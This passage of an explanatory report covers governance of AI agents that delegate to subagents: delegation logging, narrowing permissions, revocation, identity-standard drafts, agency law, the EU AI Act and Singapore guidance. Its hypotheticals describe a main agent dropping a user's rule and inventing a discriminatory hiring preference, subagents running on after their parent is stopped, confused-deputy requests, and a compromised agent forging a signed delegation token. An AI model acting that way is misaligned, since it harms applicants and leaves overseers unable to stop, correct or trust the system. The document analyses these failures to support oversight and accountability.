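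Privacy and confidentiality are stronger objections. A delegation message may contain a customer's name, a medical detail or a password, and a central log exposes these to everyone who can search it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) lists this among the tensions in its own design, which also depends on detailed records.

Anthropic's products differ in how much they record by default. According to Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, the monitoring records for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, include full details automatically. Claude Code leaves out the text of prompts and tool inputs unless someone turns it on. Even then, according to Anthropic, the standard event log cuts each value in a tool's input at 512 characters, or roughly 85 words. A 150-word delegation message would lose almost half its text, including any restriction at the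 end. A more detailed form of tracing, still in beta, keeps up to 60 kilobytes of each value by default.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise in which full records are kept of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. This suits tool results better than delegation messages, because an agent writes the message before anyone knows what the task will touch. The sales summary looked low-risk until step 3. An organisation could instead keep every delegation message for a limited time, with restricted access, and be more selective about tool results, which take up more space and often contain more personal data.

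*Mandato* (2026) offers a less intrusive option. It attaches a short statement of purpose to every log record, partly to help organisations check that they use personal data only for its declared purpose, as EU data protection law requires. A purpose such as "fourth-quarter sales summary" would make the pay table stand out without revealing the rest of the message. But it wouldn't show whether the message had left out one of the user's conditions.

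People may also need to know that nobody has changed a stored message. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), the user digitally signs the original prompt. Each agent signs what it passes on and links it to what came before, so later changes are detectable. A valid signature shows which agent sent a message, but an agent can validly sign a message that omits the £40 limit from the restaurant request.

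### Authority that only narrows

Delegation records can reveal that a task has spread, but permissions can stop it from spreading. Several proposals from August 2026 use the same basic rule, which Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, write as

*S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent),

where *S* is the set of things an agent may do. Because the rule applies at every hand-over, a subagent at any depth can never have a permission that the main agent lacked. Its permissions must also expire no later than its parent's.

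Sharma and Shah extend this to money and other budgets, so a subagent cannot receive more than its parent has left. *Mandato* applies it to human approval, so if the parent needs a person to confirm a payment, its subagent needs one too.

In the sales example, the main agent could give a subagent permission to read only the sales spreadsheet, and the subagent would then be unable to open the pay table. But the rule also lets a parent pass on all of its permissions. If the user can open the pay table and all the agents inherit the user's full access, the four steps in the example break no rule. Someone has to choose a smaller set of permissions, and in Zou and colleagues' design the parent agent requests them for its subagent. A main agent that misjudges a task may therefore request the wrong permissions.

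Narrow permissions can also fail when agents work for one another. For example, a subagent that isn't allowed to read the pay table might ask an agent that is, and the second agent might assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority each time an agent takes a privileged action, not only at the start of the task. The check should establish that the person behind the task has authorised the action, since an agent's request doesn't prove that. Repeating the check also catches permissions withdrawn during the task.

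Cancelling a parent's authority should also cancel the authority of all its descendants. In *InterSAGE*, each agent has a digital credential linked to its parent's, and a check follows these links back to a central registry. If anyone has cancelled a credential along the way, the check fails for every agent below it. But the cancellation takes effect only at the next check, so a subagent that has already downloaded the pay table can continue to analyse its copy.

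### Subagents that outlive their parent

If a user stops a main agent because it has misunderstood the task, subagents running as separate processes can keep editing files or buying services with no parent agent to report to. Reid and colleagues attribute this problem to gaps in how organisations track agents and shut them down.

They recommend that a main agent tell its subagents to stop whenever it shuts down. But a crashed main agent may be unable to send that message, so they also suggest time limits on each subagent and caps on the number of subagents and their resource use.

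Shorter time limits can keep subagents from working long after a user stops the main agent. Suppose the main agent and its subagents all have authority until 5 p.m., and a user stops the main agent at 2 p.m. Unless someone cancels the subagents' authority, they could continue for three hours. If their permissions lasted only ten minutes and the main agent had to renew them, they would lose access by 2:10.

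Linked delegation records would help an organisation find these subagents. The organisation could list every delegation under the one it stopped and look for actions after it stopped that one. Mishra and Sharad's list of actions includes starting a subagent but not ending one, so a subagent with no recent actions on record could be finished or still working. An organisation could add an entry for ending a subagent, since the researchers designed the list for others to extend.

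### What organisations can use in late 2026

Some tools already do part of this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can record a subagent's steps under the parent agent's call that started it, so the whole delegation chain appears as one trace. This tracing is in beta and off by default. AAIF, an industry group for agent software, reports that OpenHands, Goose and OpenClaw can also export traces from which a developer can reconstruct a run as a tree.

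These records can have gaps. By default, if Claude Code can't reach the server that stores them, it keeps working without warning the application. It also loses any unsent records if someone kills the process. When a company builds its own service on Claude Code, the records identify the company's login, not the customer who made the request, unless the developer adds the customer's identity.

All of these products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its rules for describing AI agents, set out in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, are still marked "Development", and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release of the AI rules as of August 21. TinyFish points out that the fields for an agent's name, number and version identify the software that ran but not the person who authorised it.

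Identity standards could supply the missing link. Many websites and apps use OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to a user's account through a digital token. An extension, RFC 8693, lets a token list the agents in a delegation chain. But *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), an IETF draft from July 2026, objects that the extension does not force permissions to narrow. It also describes a flaw that lets a compromised agent combine parts of two real delegations into a properly signed token for a chain that never existed. Such a token could lead an investigator to the wrong person.

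Sweeney's remedy, which would also cancel descendants' access in real time, is one of several internet drafts, the working papers from which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops standards. Another draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, would add a verifiable record of each delegation to the token. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, released it in March. The June version, IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), expires on December 8.

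The IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) requires each agent's authority to be a subset of its parent's. It also requires that tools be able to check this without contacting the server that issued the permissions. This avoids a delay at every call but makes cancellation harder, because a tool that relies only on the token will keep accepting it until it expires, even if someone has cancelled the parent agent.

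All these drafts are works in progress, and so are the larger designs. Zou and colleagues have left performance tests and experience from real use to later papers, and Sharma and Shah describe their design as a draft.

A company that wants linked delegation records currently has to build part of the system itself. It can attach the customer's identity and its own task number to every Claude Code run, and Claude Code will include both in the records it exports. The file store, customer database and chat service will still keep separate logs, so the company must also add the task number to those logs or send the agents' calls through a gateway.

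## The law of agency and the EU AI Act: who answers for a subagent's work

A delegation record can show that a subagent opened the pay table and whose task it was working on, but not who must compensate an employee whose salary then appeared on Slack. The common law has long had rules for deciding this when subagents are human, but they work only if everyone in the chain is a person or an organisation.

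### The rule for human subagents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) defines an agent, roughly, as someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The Restatement is a summary of American case law that judges often follow, although it isn't a statute. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, which can come from the principal's instructions or from what the principal has led others to believe. The agent then answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

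Suppose a homeowner hires an estate agent and allows that agent to bring in a second agent to show the house. According to OnlineEd's *Subagent* (2026), a glossary entry on real estate law, the second agent owes duties to both the homeowner and the first agent, and can bind the homeowner just as the first agent can. If the second agent wrongly tells a buyer that the roof is new, the buyer may have a claim against the homeowner, who can then hold the first agent responsible.

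An agent who lawfully appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's work. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, the agent isn't responsible for that work to outsiders, such as a buyer. If the agent had no authority to appoint a subagent, section 2350 treats the subagent as working for the agent alone, with no connection to the principal.

This gives the agent in the middle good reason to choose a competent subagent, pass on the instructions accurately and check the work. A main agent has the same three jobs when it delegates, but it can't lose money, a licence or a client by doing them badly.

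### Why the chain breaks with software

In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) explains that an agent can be a human being or an organisation but not a machine or a computer program, even one that acts as an intermediary. A program can't consent to the relationship, own anything or be sued. The agents and subagents in an agent tree are therefore not agents in the legal sense.

If a company's main agent leaves a condition out of a delegation message and a customer loses money, the customer can sue the company but not the agent. The company can't recover the loss from the agent either. It can recover only from other people and firms, such as the maker of the model or the business that built the system, and its contracts with them may limit how much.

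### Whether courts should borrow the rules anyway

Some scholars would apply parts of agency law to software without treating it as a person. In a 2011 book, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that this would give courts a familiar way to decide which of a program's deals bind its user. For example, a company would have to pay for 100 chairs if its purchasing agent ordered them within its usual limits. But it would have a good reason to refuse to pay for a £50,000 order if the seller accepted it knowing the agent's limit was £5,000.

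Agency law also generally treats what an agent learns in connection with its duties as known to the principal in dealings with outsiders (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Suppose a subagent reads that a supplier's safety certificate has expired but leaves this out of its report. If the rule applied to software, the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that the information never reached a person.

The same rule could be harsh on a company that runs a large tree of agents. In the earlier example with 155 subagents, most of the reports never reached even the main agent. A court that applied the rule to every report would treat the company as knowing facts that nobody had seen. That may be fair for a safety certificate the company had specifically asked about, but less so for a remark buried in an unrelated document.

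In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses agency law to describe the problems AI agents create, but doubts that its usual remedies will work. Principals normally control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. These methods are much less effective on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale they can't follow.

Applying the rule on authority to AI agents would also create a loophole. Under that rule, a person who never allowed an agent to appoint subagents may not be responsible for them. A company could therefore deny responsibility whenever its main agent delegated on its own initiative, as OpenAI's products allow. But the company chose the product and could have limited delegation or turned it off, while the customer could do neither.

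The rule for human agents is useful for software in that it binds the principal to work done on its behalf and makes it hard for the principal to plead ignorance. The part that makes the middle agent answerable isn't useful, because a court can't enforce it against software. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose shifting oversight to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents. That would put the duty on the people who decide how agents delegate, which is the nearest practical substitute for being able to sue the middle agent.

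### Two organisations that had not checked the output

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

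In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple and would apply to many other businesses.

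The second matter never went to court. In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After publication, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used generative AI, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

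Neither matter concerned an agent that had started other agents. But Air Canada would still have been liable for what appeared on its website, and Deloitte would still have sold the report under its own name, if 30 subagents had done the work. The standard of care might change, however. A court that asks what a careful company would have checked could expect a company that uses subagents to check their instructions as well as the final answer.

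Companies that supply AI can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly given Workday the job of rejecting candidates. The ruling applied agency law to Workday, not its software, and did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

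Adam Leon Smith notes in the post *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will hold makers strictly liable for defective AI systems from late 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9 of that year and covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who only missed a job because of a faulty screening agent would need a different legal basis for a claim.

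### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis that shares its title with Smith's post, explains that the Act doesn't formally define an agent because it defines AI systems by function, so that the law wouldn't have to be rewritten as technology changed. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note, reports the Commission's confirmation that the Act fully covers agents.

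The Act places its main duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Both must be people or organisations, so a main agent can't be the deployer of its subagents. The Act thus leaves the same parties responsible as the common law does.

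Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment. They were due to apply to these uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates as of December 2026 are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 |
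| Logging, human oversight and deployers' duties for uses such as recruitment (Articles 12, 14 and 26) | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement also softened the AI literacy rule. Firms must still take measures to help staff understand the AI they use, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

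Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a firm starts using a recruitment system before December 2, 2027, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the model, or letting a main agent spawn subagents for the first time, would count as a significant change. Adding subagents seems a strong candidate, because it changes who writes the instructions.

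### Thirty subagents screen 600 applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a firm in the EU receives 600 applications for a job. A personnel manager tells the main agent to shortlist the best 20 and not to count career breaks against anyone. The main agent starts 30 subagents and gives each one 20 applications to score. Its message to the seventeenth subagent leaves out the rule about career breaks and adds a preference for continuous employment. Several parents who took time off work get low scores, and the manager approves a shortlist that excludes them.

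This is a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act, which lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The main agent used the scores to rank people, and the European Commission gives rankings that serve as a primary input to hiring decisions as an example of a high-risk use. That weakens an argument the firm might make, that the Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks applies because each subagent did only a small, routine part of the work. The manager's signature wouldn't change the classification either. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

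The firm's duties depend on where it got the system. If it bought a finished screening product, the seller is the provider and must build in the logging and the means of oversight. If the firm built the system itself on a general agent product, it is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a firm also becomes the provider if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

A firm that becomes a provider in this second way can normally ask the original maker for technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But under the 2026 amendment, the maker doesn't have to provide these if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That rule has no such exception, so the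 firm could use the agreement to insist on readable delegation messages.

#### What the firm must log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The Act lists the minimum contents of these records only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. For a recruitment system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

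In this case, the firm would need at least the following to find and correct the mistake:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Delegation messages | The seventeenth subagent had a different instruction |
| Applications given to each subagent | Which 20 people the firm must reassess |
| Scores and reasons | Whether the instruction affected the results |
| The main agent's ranking | Who may have lost a place on the shortlist |
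| The manager's changes and approval | What the manager did to check the work |

An ordinary log of tool calls, times and outputs might contain only the second and third. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is an interpretation of Article 12, not a ruling. But a log without the delegation message, where the discriminatory rule first appears, would probably not help identify the risk in this example. Darapaneni and colleagues propose an audit trail with one entry for every hand-over between agents, which would add only 30 entries here.

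Under Article 26, the deployer must keep the automatic logs that are under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If the agent maker encrypts the messages, as OpenAI does in Codex with some models, the deployer could keep its copy and still be unable to read it.

#### Who must understand the output

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

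The Act doesn't require anyone to read everything the subagents wrote. The manager does need to understand what the scores mean, which is difficult when 30 subagents have each scored different people. A 7 from a strict subagent may indicate a better application than an 8 from a generous one, so an applicant's place could depend on which subagent read the application. The provider could test for this by giving the same five applications to all 30 subagents. This would add 145 readings to the original 600 and show the manager how much the subagents' standards differed.

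The stop button needs to stop the main agent and every subagent below it. Article 14 requires that the system come to a halt in a safe state, and it hasn't done so if subagents continue to score people or write to them after the main agent stops.

It is harder to establish whether the manager's oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing isn't suited to this requirement. An inspector can easily check that a stop button works, but can't check in the same way whether a manager is aware of relying too much on the scores.

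#### What else the firm owes applicants

The firm must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. It must also monitor the system. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A complaint from one of the rejected parents could trigger this duty if the firm investigated and found the faulty instruction.

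Suppose a subagent also emails applicants to ask about gaps in their employment history. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, agents that may deal with people must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, including in systems with several agents. An email that names only "the screening coordinator", meaning the main agent, wouldn't be enough, because the applicant needs to know which firm to hold responsible.

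### Singapore's guidance on delegation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it updated in May and June. Conventus Law lists the framework among Singapore's non-binding instruments, but it is more specific than the AI Act about delegation.

IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. It acknowledges that existing identity systems have trouble when agents "spin up multiple sub-agents". For now, it recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. When there are many layers of subagents, a subagent's identity may be tied only to the agent above it, so the organisation would have to follow the links up to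 a person or a department.

IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority be limited to its task, expire after a set time and generally be non-transferable. People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the organisation should clearly record these delegations. The limit on transfer resembles the old common-law rule that an agent needs permission to appoint a subagent. IMDA's approach is stricter than *InterSAGE* or OpenAI's Agents API, where a subagent can have the same access as its parent.

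In the recruitment example, a non-transferable permission would stop the main agent from passing its access to the applicant database to all 30 subagents. The firm would have to give each subagent access to its own 20 applications. That would limit a data leak, but it wouldn't have prevented the faulty instruction, since the seventeenth subagent needed to read its applications anyway. Like Reid and colleagues, IMDA also recommends that agents communicate in a fixed structure instead of free text. That would help more here, because the structure could include a required field for how to treat career breaks.

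IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent, and suggests that they approve important or irreversible actions. In one of its case studies, customers of X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, keep human approval for shortlisting and final selection. X0PA also trains them to expect mistakes about unusual career paths. A manager with that training might have checked how the subagents had treated people with career breaks.

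IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule the agents and how long they take to decide, to find out whether approval has become a formality. If a manager approves all 20 job applicants on a list in 40 seconds, the firm has reason to investigate. A low rate of overruling can mislead, because even a careful reviewer will find little to overrule if the system is good. The time spent is probably the better warning sign, since nobody can assess an applicant in two seconds.

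### What a signature can attest

Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't require anyone to sign the shortlist. A firm may still want a signature as evidence of oversight. But IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that showing who holds which position is not enough. It calls for evidence of a named reviewer with the power to decide, a rule for when to step in, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

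The firm keeps its duties as deployer even when the manager signs, and a rejected applicant can still bring a claim against it. The firm may use the signature to decide whom to blame internally, so the signature should cover only what the signer could check.

In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. In the recruitment case, the personnel manager could similarly answer for the instruction and the review, and the technical team for the logging and the stop button.

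The manager's own statement could take several forms:

| Statement | What the manager must have done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| "I approve these 20 names." | Read the shortlist | A few minutes |
| "I reread two applications from each subagent and agreed with the scores." | Read 60 applications, at five minutes each | 5 hours |
| "I compared every delegation message with my instruction." | Read 30 messages of 150 words | About 19 minutes, plus time to compare |

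The first statement does not cover the 580 people who were left out. The second is much better, and taking two applications from each subagent is safer than choosing 60 at random, which would include none of the seventeenth subagent's applications about 12% of the time. But if five of that subagent's 20 applicants had taken career breaks, two applications chosen at random from its batch would include none of the five 55% of the time, and the manager would then see nothing wrong.

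The third is the quicker of the two real checks and would expose the fault directly, because the message omits the rule and includes the invented preference. It wouldn't show whether the other 29 subagents followed their instructions, so the manager has reason to do both checks. If the messages are encrypted, the manager can't honestly sign the third statement. The firm could then have a person write one fixed instruction for all 30 subagents and send it with ordinary software, so the manager could sign for the exact words each subagent received.
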